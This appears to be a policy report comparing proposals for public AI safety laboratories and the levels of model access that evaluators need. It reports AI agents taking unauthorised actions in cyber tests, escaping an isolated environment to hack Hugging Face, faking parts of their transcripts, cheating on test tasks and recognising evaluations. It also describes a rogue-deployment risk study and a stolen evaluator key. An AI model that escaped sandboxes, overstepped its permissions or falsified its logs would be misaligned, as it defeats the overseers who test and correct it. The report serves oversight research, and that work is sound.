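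CAISI+ would have separate directorates for evaluation, research and emergencies. The evaluators would test frontier models for dangerous abilities, for tendencies such as deceiving people or seeking power, and for usefulness as weapons. The researchers would run and fund work on making models reliable and keeping them under control. The emergency staff would warn the White House about severe threats. By law, the director would be the president's principal adviser on AI risks, with the right to submit warnings to the President's Daily Brief (a summary of intelligence) and to call emergency meetings of senior national security officials.

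The Federation proposes phasing in these changes over 18 months or more. In the first six months, CAISI would arrange to use classified computers at the Department of Energy's laboratories and agree with developers on how to get access to a model in a crisis. In the next six months, it would introduce special hiring rules and set up the director's line to the National Security Council. It would start to build its own high-security facility and run all three directorates only after a year.

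The Federation hoped for full capacity by early 2027, which is now weeks away, and Congress has not yet written even the existing centre into law. Using an existing institute saves the time needed to set up an office and negotiate first agreements, but the institute still has to wait for Congress to fund it.

*A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's summary of the plan, adds two early measures: a guaranteed minimum share of existing funds and an exemption from the Freedom of Information Act for sensitive commercial information. Under the Act, anyone can request a federal agency's records, including competitors of a company whose model the agency has tested. The Act already protects trade secrets, but developers may not want to depend on a court to decide whether a list of prompts that defeat their safeguards counts as one.

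The emergency role could make developers less open with the researchers. Suppose a developer lets CAISI+ study an unfinished model, and the researchers find that it gives good advice on making a pathogen. The developer would like two weeks to fix the problem, but the director may feel obliged to tell the president that evening. A developer that expects this will share its models later, or share less. Separate directorates help only a little, because they report to the same director. A written rule about which findings go to the White House would help more. Still, it would be hard to defend a laboratory that had nobody to tell when it discovered an imminent danger.

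A more serious weakness is that the institute would depend on whichever administration is in power, and CAISI has already stopped publishing its reports on particular systems under the current one. The Federation's safeguards are a five-year authorisation with its own line in the budget, a review by Congress's auditors after three years, a National Academies study of the institute's scientific rigour, and annual reports to Congress. The annual reports would probably protect the institute's independence most, because it could not withhold all its findings if it had to report its risk assessments to Congress. But none of these measures would stop a president from replacing the director.

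A British plan from 2023 would give a government institute a regulatory role as well. The institute, provisionally named Sentinel, would be a national laboratory that tests and interprets the most capable models, and it would aim to become the "brain" of an international regulator within five years. The plan's supporters argue that nobody yet knows how to regulate such models, so writing the rules requires research, and a regulator without researchers would soon be enforcing outdated tests. Sentinel would also fund types of AI that companies neglect, such as more interpretable algorithms. To get companies to cooperate, the government could offer them public data for training or refuse to buy powerful models that Sentinel had not tested. Britain would build the laboratory first and then invite other countries to join.

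UK AISI, founded later that year, does much of the testing that Sentinel would have done, but it has remained a research institute with an advisory role. Having only an advisory role may have helped it. OpenAI shared unfinished safeguards with UK AISI, which a company would hesitate to do with people who could decide whether it may sell the product. Sentinel's supporters could reply that a company will be open voluntarily only as long as it can accept the results.

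### A national laboratory run by a contractor

Civil service rules make it hard for a government institute to hire AI researchers quickly or pay them well. One way around this is a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a laboratory that the US government pays for and an outside organisation runs. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, is an FFRDC run by the California Institute of Technology. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* argues for an FFRDC sponsored by the Commerce Department.

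The National AI Laboratory would develop ways to measure and compare models, look for security risks in American and foreign ones, and advise the department on standards, trade and export controls. It could recruit from the same pool as the companies, and its researchers could publish. The Federation thinks this freedom would attract people who are tired of working on a company's proprietary agenda but would never join the civil service.

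The legal form of a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) also suits a laboratory that handles competing developers' secrets. Federal procurement rules give an FFRDC more access to sensitive government and supplier data than an ordinary contractor has. In return, it may not use that access to compete with private companies. But the rules do not require a developer to hand over its models.

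To found an FFRDC, a department has to do the following:

1. Show that no existing organisation can meet the need, that the department can fund the laboratory steadily, and that the government has enough experts to judge the work.
2. Publish at least three notices over 90 days in the Federal Register and on the government's contracting website, describing the laboratory and asking for comments.
3. Put the plan before the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, part of the White House budget office, for review.
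4. Choose an autonomous operator that will act in the public interest and has no conflict of interest.
5. Write a sponsoring agreement, which can last up to five years and is renewable.

Commerce has done this once before, for its National Cybersecurity FFRDC. It gave notice on 22 April 2013 and awarded the contract to MITRE, a non-profit organisation, 17 months later, on 24 September 2014. The Department of Homeland Security's experience with a centre it announced in 2008 suggests that it takes 12 to 18 months to get from notice to full operation. The compulsory notices account for only three of those months. Most of the rest is presumably spent defining the work precisely enough for organisations to bid on it, comparing the bids and negotiating a contract.

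A new operator may then need several more months to hire staff and get access to models, so the first useful results could easily take two years. Models' success rate on UK AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks rose more than fivefold over a period of about that length. If the laboratory stuck to the research plan in its first notice, some of its questions would already be answered by the time it opened. The Federation suggests starting with a prototype of a few dozen people to show results sooner.

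Commerce could save time by giving the work to an existing FFRDC. The Federation considers several and finds that none has the right mission. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University works for the Department of Defense, the cybersecurity centre covers only security, and national laboratories such as Los Alamos mainly use AI to speed up other sciences. Extending one of these missions to cover frontier models would be mission creep, a common complaint about FFRDCs.

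The new laboratory would also be prone to mission creep. Its proposed duties already include helping with government purchasing guidelines and workforce training, which have little to do with learning what developers cannot learn alone. It would get its work through contracts with government agencies, and each new contract would be a reason to expand its duties. A narrow sponsoring agreement would help, as would requiring the laboratory to explain why no company or private evaluator could do a proposed project.

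The other familiar problem is micromanagement. After concerns about how the Department of Energy managed its FFRDCs, the department adopted a system with more oversight, and people then complained that the laboratories had lost flexibility. A panel convened by the Institute for Defense Analyses, which itself operates FFRDCs, concluded that the best sponsors decide only what they want to know and let the laboratory decide how to find out. For example, Commerce might ask whether a family of models hides dangerous abilities and let the staff choose between retraining the models and examining their internal computations.

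That division of labour works only if Commerce has staff who can judge the laboratory's work. The Federation would give this job to CAISI, which would supervise the laboratory and exchange staff with it. A contractor-run laboratory would therefore still need a strong government institute. If CAISI lost its experts, the department would fail one of the legal tests for sponsoring an FFRDC and might also start to micromanage work it no longer understood.

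Sponsorship by Commerce raises a further difficulty because the department wants American companies to sell more AI abroad. The Federation presents the laboratory partly as a way to increase these sales, since trusted tests would reassure foreign buyers. Over several years, promoting exports and testing reliably may well be compatible, because buyers would learn to ignore a laboratory that approved every American model. But the two aims could conflict sharply if the laboratory found a problem with a major American model just before it went on sale. The operator's duty to act in the public interest would give some protection, though the sponsor would still decide whether to renew the agreement.

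### Compelling the companies to cooperate

Both the enlarged CAISI and the National AI Laboratory would start with whatever access developers agreed to give. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), by the economist Samuel Hammond, would instead require OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to join a venture overseen by officials at the Department of Energy or another civilian agency. The companies would disclose their plans in confidence, agree on safety rules and do safety research together, while continuing to sell their own products.

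A government can address free-riding directly by compelling developers to contribute. In the earlier example of five developers, a company that paid for the research alone would lose $6 million, but each would gain $2 million if the government made all five share the cost. Compelling people to share ideas is harder. A company can send its second-best researchers and keep its most useful findings to itself, and an official would struggle to prove this.

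Hammond would sort AI work into three tiers, like the safety levels of biological laboratories. Companies could continue low-risk work, including nearly all existing products. For medium-risk work they would have to disclose their plans, accept tests and outside audits, and keep the weights secret. They could do high-risk training only in government data centres with no connection to outside networks.

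Hammond's example of medium-risk research was the development of models slightly more powerful than GPT-4, which was then the best available. Today's frontier models are far more powerful. A law that had copied his example would now apply rules meant for unusual products to every developer's ordinary ones. Hammond wanted the thresholds to be adjustable, and his example shows that officials would have to adjust them often.

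The plan also goes beyond a public laboratory as defined here, because Hammond wants the government to train models more powerful than any that companies can afford to build. This would reveal dangerous abilities years before they reached the market, and it would let researchers deliberately train badly behaved models to study how they fail. An obvious worry is that the project could create the danger it was meant to study. Hammond replies that he would rather encounter such a system under controlled conditions, where people might catch it and would then have solid evidence for stopping. His argument is reasonable for studying models that someone is about to build anyway, but weaker for building one years early, since the government would have to keep its weights secret all that time.

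### An international laboratory

Whoever runs a national laboratory, its findings may not convince other countries, especially when it tests their companies' models. Findings from a laboratory that belonged to many countries might be more persuasive.

A 2023 proposal for an international AI Safety Project is based on CERN and ITER, the experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. The project would bring leading researchers together with engineers and large computers, and get access to AI models through agreements with developers. Unlike CERN, which is purely intergovernmental, it could include companies and charities. The American and British governments would probably lead it at first, and membership would widen later so that more countries would accept the results. The project would publish its safety findings but could license other inventions cheaply to its members, giving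 governments a reason to join.

One objection to this plan is that safety research is best done close to the people building the models. Its supporters suggest that researchers at the companies could hold second posts at the project. That would keep them close to frontier development, but it would also let employees of one developer see another developer's model. The project would need strict rules about who could work on what, and these would prevent some of the collaboration it was meant to enable.

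Developers would also worry that participants might copy their models. The proposed answer is to limit who can join, divide up sensitive information, and give researchers only the access their work requires. People can write many evaluations with black-box access, and researchers studying a model's internal computations can often use an older model. Limiting access this way would not work for comparing several companies' training runs, which requires white-box access to recent models.

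Chatham House points to CERN's constitution as a possible template. Each member state sends two delegates to CERN's governing council, one representing its government and one representing its scientists. Each state has one vote, and the council decides by simple majority. Members fund the organisation directly, and a treaty gives it legal privileges and immunities that help insulate it from political pressure. Chatham House thinks a similar structure could protect an AI laboratory from capture by large companies and domination by any one country.

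The comparison with CERN is weakest on who owns the equipment. CERN's members built the accelerators together, so their council can decide who uses them. An AI safety laboratory's most important equipment would be the models, which belong to companies based mostly in the United States and China. Under CERN's voting rule, a majority made up of countries without a frontier developer could decide how the laboratory treated American companies' secrets. The American government would be unlikely to join on those terms, and without it the laboratory would have trouble getting access to American models. If the United States got a veto instead, the laboratory would lose some of the neutrality that justified making it international.

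*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) takes its precedent from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists handle the most dangerous viruses. The paper, from Canada's Centre for International Governance Innovation, compares a shared laboratory with a national project to build AGI. It considers how to protect proprietary research, prevent leaks and respond if the work reveals a threat to global security. Biological laboratories are a good source of rules for handling dangerous material, but individual countries run most of them, so they are less useful for working out how rival governments could share a laboratory.

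The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, have each used the name "CERN for AI" for a different plan, an international institution that would develop frontier models itself. It would always have access to its own models, but it would need far more computing power than a safety laboratory and would compete with private developers. Developers that might share an unreleased model with a safety laboratory would have good reason not to share it with a rival, even one owned by governments.

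Chatham House warns that a CERN-like body for AI could be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary. A cheaper alternative is to use the international network of AI institutes, which already runs joint tests without a shared building, a treaty or a common budget. Its members could agree to examine the same models with the same software, and build a shared laboratory only if they found questions they could not answer this way.

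### Whether inspectors should come first

Some advocates of international control would rather start with an inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Chatham House suggests that the IAEA may be a better model for AI than CERN. It says the same of the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets safety standards for air travel, and of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research.

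The case for starting with inspectors is that a safety method does no good if nobody uses it. A government that makes its companies slow down to apply one wants to know that other governments are doing the same, which inspectors could check and a research laboratory could not. Inspectors could begin with things that are fairly easy to observe, such as large data centres and the chips inside them, without seeing any company's model weights. Once developers were used to inspections, they might more readily accept deeper access for research. An inspectorate would also need fewer of the scarce people who can do original safety research.

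Political interest in such oversight has grown. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that 21 countries and the European Union called on 22 September 2026 for international oversight of frontier AI. This call fell short of an agreement to admit inspectors.

The history of nuclear energy supports both sides. In 1946 an American government study, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, proposed an international authority that would own and run the most dangerous nuclear facilities. The United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on a plan based on it, but in 1957 they accepted the IAEA, which had a much narrower role. This suggests that rivals will agree to inspections before they agree to pool their facilities. CERN, however, was founded in 1954, three years before the IAEA. It did not have to wait for inspectors because it did no weapons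 work, and a laboratory studying frontier AI models cannot easily promise the same.

Putting inspectors first is a problem because they need to know what to measure. A nuclear inspector can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment, but nobody has a comparable way to measure whether a model will deceive its users, and some models can recognise the tests that evaluators now use. A certificate based on such tests could give false reassurance backed by the authority of a treaty.

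Whether the laboratory or the regulator should come first depends on what the inspectors will inspect. They could count chips and check the size of training runs before any new laboratory existed, but they could not reliably certify that a model is safe until a laboratory had produced better tests. This is why Sentinel's supporters wanted to build the laboratory first and let the regulator grow out of it.

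### A body run by the companies

The companies may found their own organisation before any government acts. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three developers planned to launch a standards body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would operate without government oversight. As of early December, the developers had apparently not launched it.

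The original idea gave the government a larger role. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). FINRA is a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Nine days later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* described such a body as something the industry and the administration could soon agree on.

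The fullest public account of the White House's effort to set up a public-private regulator is in Chinese, in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which summarises The Information's reporting. The White House had drafted an executive order for the regulator, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

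Anthropic, OpenAI and Google began discussing an AI safety standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate testing and auditing, The Information reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

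SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also specify what developers must do to keep their existing voluntary safety promises. These jobs are useful because, for example, if five companies each define an "incident" differently, nobody can tell whether incidents are becoming more common.

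The planners had not decided whether SAFA would test models itself. 李 reports that some of them doubted CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted to supplement CAISI's work. If SAFA tested models, it could take over some of a public laboratory's simpler functions, such as running the same tests on several companies' models. Its members could also give it more access than they would give a government.

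The reported plans for SAFA do not include a research programme, so they leave out most of the work that developers cannot do alone. SAFA could use secret government knowledge in its tests only if CAISI supplied it. It could in principle compare its members' training runs, but those members would control SAFA and therefore whether it published the results. Outsiders would also doubt a reassuring result from SAFA, as they doubt a single company's claims, though less so if the three rivals were watching one another.

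FINRA has two advantages that SAFA would lack. American law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, oversees its rules and penalties. A broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business, while a developer that left SAFA would lose only its membership, unless customers or insurers began to require membership. Stan notes that the plans set out no enforcement powers, and that Bill Gates and the former Meta executive Nick Clegg have both criticised the idea of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

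SAFA's scope is also uncertain. Meta and many other developers of open-weight models would probably fall outside its first round of evaluations, although its standards could apply to them if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that the founders' standards would become a barrier for competitors. For example, a company that keeps its weights secret could easily follow a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw a dangerous model, but a company that publishes its weights could not. The rule might be good, but it would be more credible if it did not come only from companies that could already meet it.

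Meanwhile, the White House has obtained weaker promises from a larger group of companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed voluntary commitments on 29 September. According to The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026), the companies have agreed to hire outside auditors and set up internal teams to monitor model safety by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. They have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

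The companies will therefore choose their auditors before SAFA can say who is qualified. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) raises this problem of who picks the watchdogs. SAFA could reduce it by assigning auditors from an approved pool and paying them out of members' fees. No auditor would then depend on pleasing a particular client, though all would still depend on the industry as a whole.

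A company-run body has the best chance of starting soon, and its common rules on incidents and audits would make a public laboratory's work easier. But having such a body would be a poor reason to drop the public laboratory. SAFA's members would share the cost of work that benefits them, but people outside the industry would have no vote on whether SAFA studies harms that fall mainly on them.

### The proposals compared

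The speed of founding in the table leaves out the time the sponsor needs to agree to go ahead. For the international project, that could take longer than everything else.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Functions | Access to rivals' models | Speed of founding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI+ | US Commerce Department | Evaluation, emergency advice, research | Voluntary agreements at first | In stages over 18 months or more | Depends on the government of the day |
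| Sentinel | UK government, later with other countries | Testing, research, advice to a regulator | Voluntary at first, perhaps compulsory later | Fairly quick, since Britain would start alone | Companies may be less open with a regulator's adviser |
| National AI Laboratory | US Commerce Department, through a contractor | Measurement, standards, security research, trade advice | Voluntary agreements | About 18 months, then hiring | Sponsor also promotes American AI exports |
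| Manhattan Project for AI Safety | US government, with the leading developers | Joint safety research, secure training and testing | Compulsory | Slow, since it needs new powers and data centres | Would build more dangerous models than companies do |
| AI Safety Project | Several governments, with companies and charities | Safety research | Agreements with developers | Probably years | Members would not own the models they need to study |
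| SAFA | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Standards, incident rules, auditor qualifications, perhaps testing | Members decide | Months | Members control the body that judges them |

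## Getting access to the developers' models

All but one of these proposals would start with whatever access the developers agree to give, which could be anything from a customer's account to a copy of the weights. A laboratory that negotiates for "access" without specifying the kind may be unable to answer its research questions. Asking for everything isn't a good plan either, because each additional kind of access exposes something the developer wants to protect.

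### What each kind of access allows and exposes

The kinds of access below are listed roughly from least to most burdensome for the developer. The order is not strict, because how closely a laboratory can examine a model is separate from which model it can examine. For example, a developer could let outsiders send questions to a secret model, or let them study the internal workings of an old one.

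Through the public interface, a laboratory can use a model as any customer does. It can compare released models, rerun a company's published tests and look for jailbreaks. This exposes little, since the product is already on sale, although customers can use a model's answers to train a rival one. However, the laboratory will find problems only after the public has the model. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), safeguards can also hide what the model can do, and rate limits can leave too few runs for a reliable result.

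A pre-release interface allows the same tests while the developer can still act on the results. But it reveals an unannounced product, and the developer has to rely on the laboratory's security as well as its own. An evaluator usually gets a key, a string of characters that works like a password for software, and anyone who steals the key can use the model. METR (2026) described such a theft from its own staff. In March 2026 an attacker found a web app that a researcher had accidentally left open, and got the AI agent running on it to reveal its key. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. That key gave access only to public models, but in May other hackers, who may have wanted frontier models, probed METR's systems. One of METR's databases contained some sensitive model outputs by mistake, and a bug had exposed them to outsiders. METR believes that the hackers did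 not get them.

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many also run classifiers that block what gets past the refusals. Testing a version without these safeguards would show whether the model could have answered a request it refuses. That version would also help anyone who stole access to it, and it can cause problems even if nobody does. When agents took unauthorised actions during UK AISI's cyber tests in July 2026, Mythos 5 was running without its cyber safeguards and with an internet connection, which was then normal for those tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took such actions in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI (2026) has since improved its monitoring and its sandboxing, the software that isolates a test.

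Current models write out their reasoning before they act, and companies often hide the raw version from customers. A laboratory that can read the raw version can begin to work out why a model did something. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. Researchers could not have known from its actions alone that it had considered the question. The raw text is commercially sensitive because a competitor could train a model on it.

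Logs of what an agent did are a useful check on what it wrote, but agents can tamper with them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test escaped their isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated by substituting a different command for the one they appeared to run. A laboratory therefore needs logs from a system that the agent cannot reach.

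Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little more on chosen examples, can bring out abilities that prompting has not. It also allows controlled experiments. Højmark and colleagues, for example, gave two copies of o3 opposite beliefs about their grader. The developer can do the training on its own computers, while the laboratory supplies the examples and questions the fine-tuned model. If examples chosen to remove a model's refusals leaked, criminals could use them.

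Access to a model's internal computations can start with something modest. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose that it produces one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A laboratory that only sees finished answers would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once, since 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.05. If the interface returns the probabilities, the laboratory can feed in the answer once and calculate

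*P*(answer) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

where *p*ᵢ is the probability of the answer's *i*th token, given the question and the tokens before it. This covers only one exact wording, so the laboratory would still have to try other ways of giving the same advice.

Those numbers can also reveal the model's width, which developers usually keep secret. To score its whole vocabulary of, say, 100,000 tokens, a model typically multiplies an internal list of perhaps 10,000 numbers by a fixed table. The width is the length of that internal list. Because the table is fixed, the model's lists of scores can vary in only 10,000 independent ways, however many questions it answers. Someone who collects enough complete lists of scores can count those ways and learn the width.

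Researchers with deeper access can see a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. They can look for a pattern that appears when the model lies, suppress it, and see whether the behaviour changes. Without this access, they have to judge the model by its behaviour, even when it may have recognised that it was being tested. A copy of the weights allows all these experiments, but whoever holds it also has the developer's product.

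Training checkpoints, the copies of a model that its developer saves during training, can show when a behaviour appeared, and the training data may show why. The data could also settle whether DeepSeek's model was trained on the public test questions on which it did so well. Without checkpoints and training data, UK AISI had to guess why models cheated on its cyber tasks. But sharing both would come close to revealing how the developer built the model.

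Finally, some models are used only inside the company. OpenAI attributes the attack on Hugging Face primarily to a "highly capable, internal-only research model" and partly to GPT-5.6 Sol. A laboratory that tested only products about to go on sale would have missed the model mainly responsible. Developers are also likely to be especially reluctant to share internal models, because these show how far ahead of their rivals they are.

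| Research task | Minimum access | What a laboratory with less will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compare products, rerun published tests | Public interface | Whether advertised scores hold up |
| Find flaws before customers do | Pre-release interface | Anything the developer could have fixed before launch |
| Measure how much a model could help an attacker | Safeguards removed | Abilities behind refusals |
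| Work out why an agent broke a rule | Raw reasoning and protected logs | Whether it had noticed the rule |
| Draw out abilities that prompts do not reach | Fine-tuning | Abilities that a little retraining would restore |
| Measure very rare answers | Token probabilities | Answers too rare to appear in a sample |
| Look for internal signs of lying | Activations | Lies that look like honest answers |
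| Trace a fault to a stage of training | Checkpoints and data records | The cause |
| Assess the risk from a company's own AI agents | Internal models, with facts about their use | Models that never go on sale |

### Whether an interface is enough

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international AI Safety Project that would need much less than the full list. Evaluations could be run through an interface. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal computations, would need weights, but perhaps not those of the latest models. If this is right, a laboratory might never have to ask for the weights of a developer's latest models, which are its most valuable secret.

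They are largely right about tests of ability. When UK AISI tests a model on a cyber range with its safeguards off, it can score the attempt by whether the model gets into the network, without looking inside the model. An interface is less adequate for finding out whether a model, or its developer, is concealing something. Charnock and colleagues note that methods which rely on inputs and outputs have proved unreliable for detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

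The most direct evidence comes from Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*. They trained small neural networks as auditors and used them for three tasks, varying each auditor's size, its access to the model and the number of queries it could make.

One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries and a larger auditor mattered more for this than access to the model's internals. In another task, the auditor had to catch a dishonest developer who sometimes reported the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Access to the internals was decisive for this, and the layers nearest the input helped most, presumably because they retain the clearest trace of the input the model received.

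In the third task, the auditors had to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Seeing one layer of activations was crucial, but further layers added little. When the auditors faced kinds of lies they had not trained on, more access did not always help, but using a larger auditor still did.

These results suggest that a laboratory could get much of the benefit of white-box access from a small part of it, and could sometimes make up for less access with more queries or computing. But the models in the first two jobs were tiny classifiers, and all the scores are lower bounds, since a cleverer auditor might do better with the same access. Earlier studies that Goyal and colleagues cite also differ on how much it helps to see a model's internals. In one, a team with the weights and training data found an objective that researchers had hidden in a model,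 while a team with only an interface did not. In another, lie detectors that read activations were only slightly better than those that did not.

The lie-detection experiment, which used a model's activations, also suggests that the laboratory could do some interpretability research without having the weights. The developer could run the model on its own computer and send the laboratory only the activations. This would be enough for studies that read the model's internal state, and slightly more elaborate arrangements would let researchers alter that state too.

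Older models work well for inventing methods. Goyal and colleagues, for example, ran their own experiments on open-weight models, which required no developer's permission. Older models are less useful for learning about a particular model. UK AISI found that Mythos 5 and other companies' models gave invalid justifications, but the problem was especially prominent in Mythos 5. Researchers who had only the other models would have found the problem but underestimated it in Mythos 5.

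A laboratory could develop its methods mostly on open-weight models, then ask developers for a few weeks of access to each new frontier model to apply those methods. This is a smaller request than permanent access, though it still includes the newest models.

### Ways to keep the weights at the company

Developers can give outsiders deep access without sending them the weights. The simplest way is to invite researchers to the office. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI invited Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

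OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. It invited the researchers back to clarify how it had put together the data and to run more experiments, then a third time to give them a fuller set of transcripts. The extra visits let the researchers correct mistakes. For example, they had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, until they learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They spent six days on the premises in total and used about $400,000 in free computing credits, much of it presumably on AI agents that read the transcripts, which were too long for people to read in full.

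Goyal and colleagues point out that the investigators could not query the main model behind the attack. They could read what it had done but could not test what it would have done under different conditions, for example if fewer of its tasks had been impossible. UK AISI was able to query Mythos 5, so it could rerun the model in simulated versions of the original test. For research into causes, limited access to the right model may be more useful than a large archive.

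Office visits have other drawbacks. The host decides who gets in and for how long, and people who work beside a company's staff may come to share their assumptions. Goyal and colleagues see a choice between a few embedded evaluators with a lot of access and a larger number of more independent ones with less. But visitors can ask the engineers what a file means, and a remote connection can't replace that.

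In a remote query, a researcher writes a program, and the developer's computers run it on the model and return the results. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access when researchers can run any process they like without copying the parameters. Limiting the size of the results makes copying very slow. If a model takes up one terabyte and the laboratory can take out 100 megabytes a day, copying all of it would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

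A size limit does not protect smaller secrets. A model's width, for example, fits into a few characters. The developer may therefore insist on reading each program before running it, and would then know what the laboratory is looking for. Even an honest developer might unintentionally train its next version to pass those particular tests. The laboratory could reduce this risk by holding back some programs until the developer has finished training.

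A secure enclave is meant to protect both sides. It is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the computer's owner cannot normally read. An evaluation could work like this:

1. The laboratory and the developer agree on a program and on which results may leave the enclave.
2. The chip produces a signed statement identifying the program it has loaded, and both sides check it.
3. The developer sends in its encrypted weights and the laboratory sends in its encrypted questions.
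4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed results.

Enclaves could be particularly useful for classified tests, because the developer would not see the questions and the laboratory would not see the weights. But they still require trust in the chip's manufacturer, and releasing the wrong results could leak either side's secrets. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves need all parties to be online at the same time, and that such tools probably have to handle large computations more efficiently before people can rely on them at scale. For now, a laboratory would do better to plan around visits and remote queries.

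### What companies have agreed to

Both national institutes get models from the leading developers by voluntary agreement. NIST announced in August 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic would give the American institute access to their major new models before and after release, and work with it to evaluate and reduce risks. Such an agreement lets a laboratory start work without a new law, but a company can give it much more access to one model than to the next.

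In 2025, UK AISI had months to work on OpenAI's biological safeguards, but the institute and Apollo Research had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Charnock and colleagues use as their standard, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Within a week, evaluators can run the tests they already have and try some obvious attacks. They rarely have time to write tests for what is new about the model or to rerun tests that went wrong. If a model required 40 new test scenarios and each took one person three days to write, six people could write them in 20 business days. Writing them in one working week would take 24 people, not counting the time needed to run the tests.

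Private evaluators have no stronger claim to access. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 blog post, corrected a common belief among safety researchers that METR had a continuing right to see models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that outsiders' access still depends on each developer's discretion, is often limited to an interface, and rarely extends to model internals or training data.

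A pilot that METR began in February 2026 gave it more access than most such arrangements. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR wanted to know whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it hard to shut down.

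METR's pilot is probably the closest precedent for a public laboratory's access, since four competitors gave the same outsider access to models they were not selling. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could leave the pilot without the public being told. If one had left because of an embarrassing result, readers would have seen only the companies that stayed. METR also tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. That may have been necessary to get them all to take part, but comparing rivals is one of the main reasons for having a public laboratory.

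### The American request to keep models from Britain

In 2026 UK AISI found that a developer's willingness to share its models may not be enough to secure access. On 1 September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to a restricted group of partners without first giving it to the institute. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, described this as the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models. Anthropic said that only some American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to widen access.

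On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). An unnamed senior official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied, though neither company would comment.

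The timing made the request more serious than a short delay might seem. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two days before the report. If an American review lasts until launch day, British testers who have to wait for it can't test the model before release.

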